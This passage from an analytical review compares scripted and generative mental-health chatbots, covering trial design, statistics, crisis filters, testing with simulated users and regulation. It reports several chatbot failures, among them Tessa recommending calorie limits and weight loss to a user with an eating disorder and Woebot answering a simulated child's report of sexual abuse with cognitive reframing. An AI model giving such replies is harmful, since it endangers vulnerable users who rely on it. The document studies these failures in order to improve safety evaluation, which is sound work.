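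This is the clearest support for generative chatbots from trials that used both kinds, but it is limited. According to Zhang, two of the trials lasted six days and the third two weeks, and none recruited patients. Improved mood among volunteers after six days is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about people who have been depressed for a year. *Designing an LLM-Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People with Depression* (2025) reports that the researchers proposed a hybrid because the model was difficult to control in complex therapeutic conversations.

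The Emohaa trial measured depression and included a group that used a rule-based chatbot. But Emohaa combined CBT exercises with a second chatbot for emotional support, so a better result could come from the extra material rather than from generated replies.

Trials with other comparators only partly fill the gap. McFadyen and colleagues found that a generative app held people's attention better than a workbook but did no more to relieve symptoms. This suggests that livelier conversation does not necessarily mean better treatment, though a workbook is not a scripted chatbot. Kuta and colleagues compared two generative chatbots and write that comparisons between types of chatbot are still needed, as do Sohn and colleagues. None of the reviews describes a trial that gave depressed patients either a scripted or a generative version of the same treatment for several weeks and then compared their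 symptoms.

### A trial that could settle it

Such a trial would recruit adults with at least moderate depression and randomly assign them to three versions of one chatbot. The first would be fully scripted. The second would follow the same session plan but let a language model word the replies, as in the Woebot trial. The third would teach the same therapy but let the model follow the conversation instead of the plan. Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of generated wording, and comparing the last two would show the effect of removing the session plan.

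The three groups' chatbots should have the same name and appearance, and each group should get the same reminders and eight weeks of access. Sohn and colleagues also recommend equalising the length and frequency of sessions. I think that would be a mistake here, because people may benefit from an open chatbot because they talk to it for longer. Researchers should instead record how often and how long people talk to the chatbot. Interviewers should rate participants' depression after eight weeks and again after six months, without knowing who was in which group.

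The size depends on the smallest difference worth finding. A reasonable choice is *d* = 0.2, about 1.2 points on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation is 5.9. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 392$$

or roughly 400 people who complete the final assessment. If 20% drop out, researchers have to enrol about 490 per group, or 1,470 in all. Testing two comparisons instead of one calls for a stricter threshold, which raises the total to about 1,800. Adjusting for starting scores works in the other direction. If starting and final scores have a correlation of *r*, the number needed shrinks by a factor of 1 − *r*², so a correlation of 0.6 would cut it by about a third.

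That is a large trial for this field but a possible one, since the biggest in Sohn's review enrolled 1,489 students. Even a null result would be useful. With 392 people in each group, the 95% interval extends only 0.14 either side of the estimate, so a difference close to zero would rule out any advantage patients are likely to care about.

The harder problem is that researchers have to keep the same model throughout a trial, and developers will have released newer ones by the time they publish. The Woebot comparison finished in November 2023 and appeared in May 2025. The scripted group offers a partial solution, because a script can stay the same for years. If researchers published the script, another team could test a newer model against it and compare their result with the earlier one, provided they recruited similar patients.

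## What is lost when a model replaces the script

A script that stays the same for years makes later comparisons easier. It also lets researchers read every message before anyone enrols and know that each user will get the planned treatment. When a reply turns out badly, they can trace it to a rule, correct the rule, and check that the correction worked, because the same input always gives the same output. When a model writes the replies, researchers have to do extra work for each of these benefits and usually recover each one only in part.

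### Reading every message beforehand

Suppose a scripted conversation has six steps, and at each step the program sends a message and the user taps one of five answers. Everyone gets the same first message, and the sixth answer ends the conversation. Even if no two paths shared a message after that first one, the writers would need only

$$1 + 5 + 5^2 + 5^3 + 5^4 + 5^5 = 3{,}906$$

messages. Real scripts need far fewer, because branches rejoin. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, report that each reviewer of Tessa's conversations got through 4,000 to 5,000 lines in two hours or less. At that speed, one clinician could read the whole tree in an afternoon.

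Now take a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A reply of 50 tokens, or two to three sentences, could be any of

$$50{,}000^{50} = (5 \times 10^4)^{50} \approx 10^{235}$$

strings. Nobody could read them all, but nobody needs to, because nearly all of them are gibberish that the model would practically never produce.

The important quantity is the number of plausible replies. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) estimates a branching factor *B*, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at an average step. A reply of *N* tokens has about $B^N$ plausible versions. In their experiments, training a raw model to be an assistant typically divided *B* by two to five, and could cut it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply. A 50-token reply would have about 10<sup>15</sup> plausible versions if *B* were 2 throughout, but only about 9,100 if *B*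 were 1.2, which is not many more than the number of messages in the scripted tree.

Even the low figure doesn't restore the script's advantage. It covers only the replies to one message at one point in one conversation. Users of a generative chatbot can type whatever they like, and each new message has its own set of replies. The count also leaves out unlikely replies, because Yang and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together make up about 90% of the probability at each step. A rare harmful reply may well start with one of the excluded tokens.

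Developers usually test a sample instead. Before the trial of generative Woebot, Campellone and colleagues had testers play 42 invented users, each with a life situation and three negative thoughts, and saw no reply that broke the guardrails. In the trial, the chatbot still gave the cheerful answer to a hungover user, which no guardrail covered.

### Giving every user the planned treatment

When a script presents its exercises in a fixed order, everyone who finishes has taken the same course, and the trial measures the effect of that course. With a model that follows the conversation, one user may spend half an hour on a CBT exercise while another with the same complaint gets half an hour of sympathy. The trial then measures the average effect of different treatments that nobody planned.

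Some of those treatments may be the opposite of what the user needs. *AI Mental Health Apps*, a 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, gives the example of obsessive-compulsive disorder. People with this disorder keep seeking reassurance, and the established treatment is to withhold it until the anxiety passes on its own. A chatbot that reassures them every time strengthens the compulsion, even if each reply is kind and true. Researchers can measure such departures from the plan afterwards, but a script prevents most of them.

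### Tracing a bad reply and correcting it

During its development, Tessa asked users to name a small healthy eating goal. One typed "Don't eat", and Tessa congratulated them on their hard work. Chan and colleagues found the line responsible and replaced it with neutral thanks for thinking about the question. After many such edits, they reviewed another 26,305 lines of users' comments and found only a few minor errors. All the reading took at most 60 hours over six months, not counting meetings and time spent on fixes.

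When a generative chatbot gives a bad reply, there is no scripted line to replace. The same billions of parameters produce its good and bad replies, which is why Sohn and colleagues write that it is hard to trace how these systems arrive at a particular response. A developer can add an instruction, tighten a filter or retrain the model, but any of these can also change replies that were fine. Editing a script can have side effects too. When Tessa's team added a reminder for users who hadn't entered an ID, the unsubscribe command stopped working. But the team could find that fault by reading transcripts, and an engineer could fix it.

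After a repair, the developer of a script can replay the conversation once and see whether the fault is gone. With a generative chatbot, one replay shows very little. If the model gives the bad reply once in 200 attempts, the chance of seeing 100 clean replays in a row without any repair is

$$0.995^{100} \approx 0.61$$

Developers can make the program always pick the most likely token, which makes replies much more repeatable. But a small change in the user's wording can still change the reply, and any reply may change when the model is next updated.

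### The trial of Tessa

Tessa had most of these protections when researchers tested it and lost them afterwards. It was based on Student Bodies, an online course that had reduced women's worries about their weight. The course worked better with human moderators, but they cost too much for a large population, so researchers at Washington University, Stanford and other universities adapted the course for a chatbot from X2AI, the company behind Tess. Users worked through an introduction and eight conversations in a fixed order, ideally two a week, on subjects such as the thin-body ideal, exercise, bingeing and healthy eating.

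Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, and her colleagues randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa or a waitlist and followed them for six months. The medical news site MDedge gives the group sizes as 352 and 348 and the average age as 21. The table shows the results from *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). Negative values of *d* favour Tessa.

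| Tessa against the waitlist | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about weight and shape | *d* = −0.20 | *d* = −0.19 |
| Belief in the thin ideal | no difference | no difference |
| Overall eating disorder symptoms | *d* = −0.29 | not significant |
| Odds of staying free of an eating disorder | 2.37 times as high | 2.13 times as high |

Depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups. The effects on weight concerns are small and only just significant (P = .03 and .04). The effect on the odds of staying well matters more. If 85% of the waitlist had stayed free of an eating disorder for six months, an odds ratio of 2.13 would put the Tessa group at about 92%, a worthwhile difference for a cheap program.

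Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told MDedge that the waitlist makes it hard to know how Tessa compares with other interventions. She made this criticism even though she sat on the board of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), which had helped pay for the trial.

### Weight-loss advice from an eating disorder chatbot

NEDA offered Tessa on its website from February 2022. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), the chatbot was for visitors at risk of an eating disorder, not for people who already seemed to have one. X2AI, by then renamed Cass, ran the program free of charge.

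In March 2023, NEDA told its helpline staff that the service, which nearly 70,000 people had used the year before, would close. KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* quotes a recording in which the chair of NEDA's board told staff to expect "a transition to Tessa", though NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later denied that Tessa was meant to replace the helpline. Whatever NEDA intended, the news led people unlike the women in the trial to use Tessa.

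Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa in late May how it supported people with eating disorders. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023) reports that the answer included resources for "healthy eating habits". When Maxwell asked for details, Tessa recommended a weekly rate of weight loss, a daily calorie limit and a calorie deficit. Such advice is common in diet plans, but it can worsen an eating disorder. Maxwell posted about the exchange and sent NEDA screenshots. NEDA took Tessa down within a day, on 30 May.

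Cass, NEDA and the researchers gave different accounts of what happened. Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, said the company added an "enhanced question and answer feature" based on generative AI in a 2022 systems upgrade that its contract with NEDA covered. He told The Wall Street Journal that the feature drew only on authoritative sources, that its answers carried disclaimers, and that Tessa had recommended consulting a healthcare provider about weight loss.

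Thompson said that NEDA "was never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them. In an email to VentureBeat, she also blamed "bad actors" for trying to trick Tessa during a surge in traffic, and said that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages had been off message. That is still about 25 messages, and Maxwell had opened with an obvious question for an eating disorder chatbot, not a trick.

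Fitzsimmons-Craft said the version of Tessa her team tested could send only prewritten responses. In WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023), she said the harmful advice was not part of her team's program and that she didn't know how it had got into the chatbot.

Nobody disputes that Tessa gave the advice or that Cass added a generative feature after the trial. The advice very probably came from that feature, because nobody admits to writing it and Rauws discussed it together with the safeguards on AI-generated answers. But none of these news reports cites a log that traces Maxwell's conversation to the feature. They also don't establish whether the contract allowed the change or whether anyone told NEDA about it.

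An earlier complaint complicates the case. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorder charity sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa recommended fruit over "unhealthy" snacks such as chips. Rauws said this text was prewritten and had nothing to do with generative AI, while Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it. The original course included a session on healthy eating, so the text fits the subject, but that doesn't establish who wrote it. If both are right, someone had added untested lines to the script.

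A script therefore protects users only if somebody compares the version in use with the version in the trial. Comparing two files of written lines takes minutes, but generated answers have no such file to compare. NEDA said it didn't know it had anything to check.

### How scripts fail

Tessa had also given harmful replies before anyone added a language model. Chan and colleagues reviewed 52,129 comments from 2,409 people who used it during development. Tessa asked one user when they had felt best about their body, and the user mentioned being underweight with visible bones. Tessa replied that it was "awesome" they could recognise a moment of confidence. The writers had expected a happy memory and scripted praise for it.

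Tessa made other mistakes because it read words without their context. One user made the sensible point that negative talk about bodies was "only hurting myself". The phrase triggered the crisis module, which asked about suicidal thoughts and then trapped the user in a loop until they typed "I broke the bot" and left for good. Another user said they could deal with such talk by changing the subject, and Tessa responded by moving to a different topic. When someone declined a challenge to post an unretouched photo because of the pandemic quarantine, Tessa suggested a more private post but didn't mention the quarantine, because its writers hadn't foreseen one.

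Replies like these are failures of a script, and better language technology was part of the remedy. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues instead that they show Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it contained a proprietary AI algorithm. Chan and colleagues do call Tessa a hybrid, but the algorithm only judged whether a user's comment was positive, negative or unsure, so that the program could select a suitable prewritten reply. The harmful praise was itself prewritten, and the team's fixes included using the algorithm more.

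The most serious known failures came from Woebot and Wysa. *2.3.1 Safety*, part of a report on technology in mental health, describes a 2018 test by the BBC reporter Geoff White. White wrote to Woebot posing as a 12-year-old who was being forced to have sex. Woebot expressed regret and praised how much the child cared about "connection". When White added that the child was scared, it suggested rewriting the negative thought to be more balanced. Neither app told the apparent victim to seek emergency help, and both missed signs of eating disorders and drug use. The Children's Commissioner for England judged the chatbots unfit for use by children. Woebot's makers updated the program and added a check that users were over 18. Wysa's makers promised an update but defended offering the app to teenagers.

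A clinician reviewing Woebot's script might have approved both replies, because they would suit an adult upset about a quarrel. They were appalling only as answers to that child's plain report of abuse. A script limits what the program can send but not what users can type, so nobody can review every combination in advance. A current language model would very probably recognise such a report, which is a real advantage.

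Predictable replies can also be wrong in the same way for everyone. Common Sense Media found that when Wysa suspected a crisis, it offered a menu of answers that included "You misunderstood". A tester who picked this after a suicidal statement could move straight on to another topic. Wysa now combines rules with a model, so it is often unclear which caused a given failure in these tests, but a designer seems to have written the menu option. Every teenager who taps it can skip the crisis prompt in the same way, but the designer can also find the option and remove it for all of them at once.

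### What hybrids keep

The table shows how much of a script's control each hybrid design keeps.

| Design | Read beforehand | Planned treatment | Traceable | Same output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model picks from written replies | yes | if it picks correctly | the text, but not the choice | mostly |
| Model words replies within a fixed plan | the plan only | mostly | the step, but not the wording | no |
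| Script plus generated answers to questions | the script only | in the script only | in the script only | in the script only |
| Open conversation plus a fixed crisis procedure | the procedure only | only in a crisis | in the procedure only | in the procedure only |
| Model drafts and a person sends | just before sending | depends on the person | to the sender | no |

A program in which the model only picks from prewritten replies keeps the most control. It could have recognised the child's message to Woebot and sent a reply that a clinician had prepared for abuse. But it can't mention anything particular to the user, and it has no good reply to a problem the writers didn't foresee. Those limits seem worth accepting for subjects where a wrong sentence is dangerous, such as abuse, suicide or eating disorders.

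Generative Woebot gave developers less control but restated users' problems far more accurately (98% against 69%). Developers could trace a badly timed exercise to the fixed session plan, but they could not trace an odd sentence in the same way. The plan preserved some control, but it kept users from changing the subject.

*Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (2024) tested a looser version of the same idea. It compared a rule-based chatbot, an unguided language model and two models guided by expert-written scripts, one through extra training and the other through instructions. The two guided models did best on the study's measures, which is good evidence that a model benefits from a script. The rule-based chatbot kept to the therapeutic plan, but people often found it rigid. Guidance makes a model more likely to deliver the planned treatment, but the model can still depart from the script.

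Tessa's later version shows the weakness of adding generated answers to a script. Even if the scripted course stayed safe, users could ask a question at any time and get an answer from outside it. Both kinds of message came from Tessa, so users had no reason to trust the generated ones less. Such a program is only as safe as its generated part, so its developers would have to test it as a generative chatbot.

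The school app Alongside follows a fixed procedure only in emergencies. When a conversation turns risky, the chatbot takes the student through set questions and alerts the school's staff. In Common Sense Media's simulated crises, a person was on the phone to the student's guardian within 15 minutes. Students keep most of the flexibility of open conversation, but the procedure helps only if the software detects the danger, and in at least one test it labelled a disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None". Detection is especially hard when the signs are spread over many messages. Wysa's testers mentioned stomach pain after eating, a fixation on a target weight and red marks on the knuckles, which can come from self-induced vomiting. The app started its crisis procedure only after one of them named a laxative.

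Sonar, another school service, lets its AI suggest replies to human coaches, who send every message themselves. A coach therefore reads each reply before the student does, though no one reads it before the trial, as they could with a script. The design keeps almost all the flexibility of a generative model, since a coach can follow any problem the student brings up, but it needs trained staff for every conversation. Tessa's developers wanted a chatbot because such staff were expensive. Common Sense Media also warns that coaches may come to approve suggestions without judging them. This is a serious weakness, because a coach who has seen hundreds of sensible suggestions has little reason to expect the next one to be harmful.

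## How to test replies that cannot be listed in advance

Most generative chatbots have no coach to approve their messages, so their developers have to use a sample of replies to judge the rest. They test the program on invented users before the trial, monitor it during the trial and read transcripts afterwards. They need a new sample whenever the model changes.

### Simulated users and expert ratings

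A simulated user is an invented patient played by a tester or a second language model. Human testers played the 42 characters in the Woebot team's rehearsal, but this is slow work, and a model can play hundreds of patients overnight.

Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, used a model for both sides of the conversation. Their chatbot runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and teaches behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which people plan rewarding activities and notice how these affect their mood. Clinical experts turned the script of an older rule-based chatbot, Cady, into instructions for the model. The instructions divide the session into seven phases and give each a goal, a test for when it is complete, and examples of good and bad dialogue. Early versions gave the model more freedom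 but followed the treatment less faithfully, so the team made the model go through the phases in order.

The simulated patients were based on four case descriptions used to train therapists. One describes Kira, a 29-year-old who has lost her job, lies awake until dawn and feels worthless. The researchers varied the patients' severity, openness to suggestions, attitude to chatbots and four other characteristics. They had each patient fill in the PHQ-9 and replaced those whose scores did not match the intended severity. Then they generated 48 sessions in German.

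Ten clinicians, eight of them still in advanced training, read whole transcripts and scored them from 0 to 6. To rate fidelity, they used the Quality of Behavioral Activation Scale, which other researchers use to rate human therapists. The scale has 14 components, and a score of 3 is satisfactory.

| Rating (0 to 6) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, all 14 components | 4.03 | 1.18 |
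| Assessing mood | 5.42 | 1.09 |
| Planning activities | 4.98 | 1.41 |
| Encouraging users to link activity and mood | 3.02 | 2.04 |
| Explaining positive reinforcement | 2.92 | 2.30 |
| Safety of messages | 5.90 | 0.37 |
| Therapeutic rapport | 4.12 | 1.45 |

The chatbot did well at steps with a clear procedure and worse where it had to use judgement. For example, it accepted an evening nap as a planned activity without checking whether a nap was a good idea for that patient. Its explanation of positive reinforcement (people repeat what they find rewarding), which a script would have given the same way every time, was satisfactory in 27 of the 48 sessions.

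The average of 4.03 is hard to judge because neither a human therapist nor Cady treated the same patients. The ratings are also imprecise. When another therapist rescored 18 of the sessions, the two fidelity scores differed by 0.68 points on average. Agreement between them was 0.55, where 1 is perfect, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.80.

Kuhlmeier and colleagues also report that the chatbot completed all seven phases in every session. They checked completion by searching for markers that the chatbot itself printed, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. One patient kept asking for general self-help advice, and another kept asking, "What if that doesn't help?" In both sessions the chatbot drifted into answering questions and struggled to deliver the treatment, but both count as complete.

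### What simulated users miss

Clinicians gave Kuhlmeier's simulated patients 2.75 out of 6 for authenticity and 1.23 for difficulty. The simulated patients readily named activities they enjoyed, whereas depressed people often can't think of any. GPT-4o played both the patient and the chatbot, which probably made the conversations smoother too, since a model is unlikely to misinterpret text written in its own style. The fidelity scores would therefore probably be lower with real users.

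A worse problem is that the safety score of 5.90 reflects the chatbot's behaviour only in calm conversations. The descriptions of some patients included suicidal thoughts, but none of the patients mentioned them, so the chatbot never had to use its crisis instructions. Kuhlmeier and colleagues recommend writing dangerous conversations in advance, in which patients move from vague hopelessness to an explicit statement of intent, and deciding beforehand at which message the chatbot should refer them to help.

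Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Ash, a mental health app from Slingshot AI, this way in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*. They took ten prompts from earlier research, covering delusions, suicidal thoughts, mania and similar problems, and generated 100 replies to each. Of the 1,000 replies, 87.7% passed and about 123 failed. The researchers planned to run the failures through Ash's filters to see whether users would have been protected, but their results section gives no figure for this.

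The published interval for the pass rate, 85.5% to 89.6%, treats the 1,000 replies as independent. That is fine for estimating the pass rate on these ten prompts, but for other crises the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 1,000. If pass rates varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval for other crises would extend about 11 points either side of the estimate. Developers would learn more from ten replies to each of 100 different crises.

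Testing with volunteers is more realistic than testing with models. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) describes a study led by Max Rollwage of Limbic, the company that made the app in the workbook trial. The researchers randomly assigned 227 people with low mood, worry or similar concerns to one live session with a CBT therapist, a plain language model, or the same model inside Limbic's system of filters and clinical instructions. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session. Limbic's system averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of CBT competence, compared with 3.2 for the plain models. It also scored higher than the therapists.

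The study's design is good because real people bring their own problems and lose patience in their own ways. But Innolitics's account of it is second-hand, and the firm sells regulatory advice to companies like Limbic. The study also covered only single sessions with people who reported no risk of harming themselves, and a transcript can look competent even if the person didn't get better.

### Filters, alarms and stopping rules

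During a trial, filters have to catch problems that testing before the trial missed. When the filters in Limbic's app detect a crisis, they direct the user to crisis support, according to McFadyen and colleagues. When a user asks for specific information about therapy, the app retrieves expert-approved text instead of relying on what the model learned in training.

A crisis filter can miss a real crisis or raise a false alarm, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions contain a real crisis. The table compares two settings of an imaginary filter. The cautious setting catches 98% of crises but also flags 5% of ordinary sessions. The strict setting catches 80% and flags 0.5%.

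| Per 10,000 sessions | Cautious setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Crises caught | 98 | 80 |
| Crises missed | 2 | 20 |
| False alarms | 495 | about 50 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 17% | 62% |

The cautious filter is the better choice for a trial, although it looks worse to the staff who answer its alarms, five out of six of which are false. Staff in a trial can read 593 transcripts, but they can't help the 18 extra people whom the strict filter misses. With millions of users, the staff may be overwhelmed, and they may stop reading alarms carefully after answering false ones all day.

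Graupensperger and colleagues chose the cautious approach in their pilot. Their filter flagged 10 of 125 users, clinicians read each flagged transcript within two hours, and none of the ten needed a phone call. One of the ten felt like a burden, and others talked about the death of a loved one. The team had excluded people with recent suicidal thoughts, which left few real crises to find, so the high proportion of false alarms doesn't mean the filter was bad.

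Ash's filter had the opposite record. It flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions, and clinicians confirmed all 76. Hull and colleagues present this as accuracy, but a filter with no false alarms may be set too strictly. It is also possible that the clinicians used a generous definition, since their task was to verify that Ash had offered these users crisis resources. To look for misses, the team checked a random sample of 1,200 sessions and found none. If the filter missed *M* of the 7,417 unflagged sessions, the chance that such a sample contains none of them is roughly

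$$\left(1 - \frac{1200}{7417}\right)^{M} \approx 0.84^{M}$$

This falls to 5% when *M* is 17. Ash could therefore have missed up to about 17 crises while catching 76, a catch rate of 82%. The true number missed may well be zero, but the sample can't show that.

Developers often summarise a filter with a single number, which hides the balance between the two errors. The usual one is F1, which combines the share of real crises caught (*S*) with the share of alarms that are real (*P*):

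$$F_1 = \frac{2PS}{P + S}$$

According to Innolitics, Limbic's risk detector has an F1 of 0.69. A filter that catches 95% of crises, with 54% of its alarms real, would have that score and be useful in a trial. A filter that catches only 54% of crises, with 95% of its alarms real, would have the same score but be dangerous. Papers should therefore report both the share of crises caught and the share of alarms that are real.

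A trial also needs rules for stopping. The Woebot team's safety plan had a stopping rule for serious events related to the study. Trials of generative chatbots should add a rule for bad replies, which usually appear before anyone is hurt. Suppose staff read 2,000 replies a week and consider one seriously bad reply per 1,000 tolerable. A program at that limit would average two a week and reach six in about 2% of weeks. A program five times worse would reach six in 93% of weeks. Pausing the trial when a week's count reaches six is a reasonable rule, although over eight weeks it would needlessly pause about one in eight trials of programs at the tolerable limit. Staff should count each conversation only once, and for some replies, such as encouragement to attempt suicide, a single instance is enough to pause the trial.

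After a pause, the developers will want to fix the program, which means the trial will test two versions. Graupensperger's team changed its chatbot between three successive groups of users. The first group wanted more guidance on how long to talk, so the team introduced timed sessions. Some later users complained that the timer cut them off. The later groups reported a stronger alliance, perhaps because of the changes. Such changes are sensible in a pilot, but the overall averages don't describe any one version. In a randomised trial, researchers should limit changes to urgent safety fixes and record the date of each.

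### Reading the transcripts

Two members of the Woebot team read each generated reply, and the principal investigator settled their disagreements. Their clean record over 2,207 replies put the upper limit on failures at about 0.14% per reply. What matters to a user is the chance of meeting at least one failure, and that grows with the number of replies. If each reply fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *k* replies is

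$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

The 81 users got about 27 generated replies each. None of the 2,207 replies failed, but if *p* is at its upper limit, about 4% of users could get a bad reply. The users averaged 267 exchanges with Woebot, most of which used prewritten messages. If a model had written all 267 replies at that same failure rate, about 30% of users could have gotten a bad reply.

Both the 0.14% and the 30% assume independence, but faults can cluster within one user's replies, as Woebot's Spanish ones did. Statisticians allow for this by shrinking the sample. If each user gets *m* replies and ρ measures how alike one user's replies are, from 0 (no more alike than anyone else's) to 1 (all fail or none do), then

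$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

| ρ | Effective number of replies | Upper limit per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,207 | 0.14% |
| 0.1 | 609 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 156 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 81 | 3.7% |

Even modest clustering makes the limit more than three times as high. The 4% figure still holds, because it can be calculated directly from 81 users without a failure (3/81 is 3.7%), which only requires users to be independent of one another. The 30% figure is less certain, and reading long conversations is the only way to find out whether it is too high or too low. If failures depend entirely on who is typing, longer use exposes no additional people to them, and the figure stays near 4%. If the model follows its instructions less closely as a conversation gets longer, the figure could exceed 30%.

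The limits also hold only if the reviewers noticed every failure. Researchers can check this by planting known bad replies among the real ones. If the reviewers catch 45 of 50, the true failure rate could be about 11% above the calculated limit. Clinicians from outside the company should do at least some of the reading. When they compare the chatbot with a scripted one, they shouldn't know which program wrote each message.

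Having people read every conversation becomes impractical after a chatbot is released. According to Innolitics, Limbic used a language model to score 19,674 real conversations and had clinicians score 128 of them as a check. That sample is probably large enough to show whether the model's average score is about right, but it is far too small to show that the model detects a kind of failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, because the sample probably doesn't contain one.

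### A model that retired before the paper appeared

The generative Woebot used text-davinci-003 on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists it among models that the company closed to new customers' projects on 6 July 2023 and scheduled for retirement on 14 June 2024. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* records that the retirements with those dates went ahead. By the time recruitment for the trial began on 4 October 2023, no other team could have set up the same model on Microsoft's service to repeat the study. Campellone and colleagues submitted their paper four months after the retirement date and published it in May 2025.

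This is a normal timetable. OpenAI says it regularly retires older models and that customers may need to update their software to keep it working. Kuhlmeier's ratings, published in September 2026, are of a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

Developers can keep trial evidence applicable to a chatbot by freezing the version that was tested. This is possible with an openly available model, which a research team can store and run on its own computers, as it can with a script. The team must also freeze the instructions, filters and settings, since a change to any of these can change the replies. However, freezing also preserves the chatbot's faults, and in a year or two patients may be using a much less capable program than the free one on their phones.

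The alternative is to update and retest. Simulated users are very useful here, because the same 48 patients can talk to both versions. Old transcripts can't simply be replayed, since a new reply changes what the patient types next. Suppose a developer wants to show that fidelity has fallen by no more than half a point on the 0-to-6 scale. With the standard deviation of 1.18 from Kuhlmeier's study, an 80% chance of success and a 5% error rate, each version needs about

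$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 1.18^2}{0.5^2} \approx 69$$

sessions. At the pace of Kuhlmeier's clinicians, rating all 138 would take between 30 and 60 hours. That is cheap next to a new trial, and there is little excuse for skipping it. The written crisis conversations need a separate test, because a good average can hide a new failure in one of them.

Retesting with simulated users can't show how real people react to an update, so developers also need to monitor the chatbot after release. Monitoring covers many more people and can detect problems nobody anticipated, but only after those problems have reached users. A rise in alarms may also have a cause other than the update, such as a new advertising campaign that attracts more distressed people.

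A trial of an old version still supports a new one if the features that probably made the treatment work have not changed. The case is strongest for a hybrid that follows a fixed session plan and uses the model only to word the replies, provided the new model does at least as well as the old one on fidelity and crisis tests. Limbic's study offers some support for this, because session quality varied between GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 when they were used alone but became similar inside Limbic's system. The case is weaker for open conversation, where the model determines the content of the treatment and a new model may deliver a different one.

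Evidence of benefit carries over from one model to another better than evidence of safety. If two models teach the same exercises equally well, their average effects on depression are probably close. But their rare failures may be completely different, and a more capable model can be more persuasive when it is wrong. The best check on a major change is a small randomised comparison of the old and new versions while both are still available.

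### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical product, a prescription chatbot built on a language model for adults with major depression who are not in therapy. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI medical devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the committee wanted stronger comparison groups than waitlists, fewer exclusions, and outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, including how well people function in daily life. It also asked for the rate of missed safety events and for testing that begins under clinicians' supervision. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports more mildly that the committee felt waitlists "may not be ideal".

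These requests are sound, and few of the trials so far would meet them. The committee only advises, so companies don't have to follow its requests.

Besides adverse events, the committee wanted companies to monitor released products for changes in performance and for overuse. FDA staff described an existing tool for updates, the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer sets out beforehand what it may change and how it will test the change. Speakers disagreed about whether such oversight can work. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, thought it nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly, especially for an understaffed agency. Nicholas Jacobson of the Therabot team proposed that developers do the testing and the FDA audit how they do it. That is more practical, but auditors would need to see the failures as well as the summaries.

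On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on generative devices of all kinds. The paper contains 26 questions, and *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) stresses that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper proposes large-scale testing before clinical use, then confirmation with representative users, then monitoring after release. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports a proposal to let companies file information about a general-purpose model with the agency. Makers of devices built on that model would still have to show that their own products are safe and effective. By early November the paper had received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

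Innolitics adds that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release if there is more monitoring afterwards. Limbic's Unpacked, which delivers CBT by telephone under clinicians' supervision, already operates on roughly that basis. It is on the American market through a pilot programme without FDA authorisation, and it excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or eating disorders. This approach makes sense for faults that show up in transcripts, but less for effects on depression or suicide, because monitoring can't establish those without a comparison group.

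Under 2025 guidance from the MHRA, the British medicines regulator, whether a mental health program counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose and what it does. A company's claims about its chatbot therefore help determine how much evidence the company must provide.

Journals have their own checklists. Authors following CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the standard checklist for randomised trials, should state which version of an AI system they tested and describe any analysis of its errors. CHART, from 2025, covers studies of chatbots that give health advice and includes details such as the model and the prompts. Campellone and colleagues used the 2010 checklist for ordinary trials, but they named their models and described the errors. For a therapy trial, authors should also publish the full instructions and the date of every change. These details can let readers judge how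 closely a newer product resembles a retired model.

### Evidence from ordinary use

The Ash app is an example of what a company can learn from its users without a trial. Hull and colleagues followed adults who used the app between May and September 2025 and answered questionnaires for up to ten weeks. Their average PHQ-9 score fell from 15.5 at the start to 10.8 after six weeks and 10.2 after ten, with an effect size of 0.93 at ten weeks.

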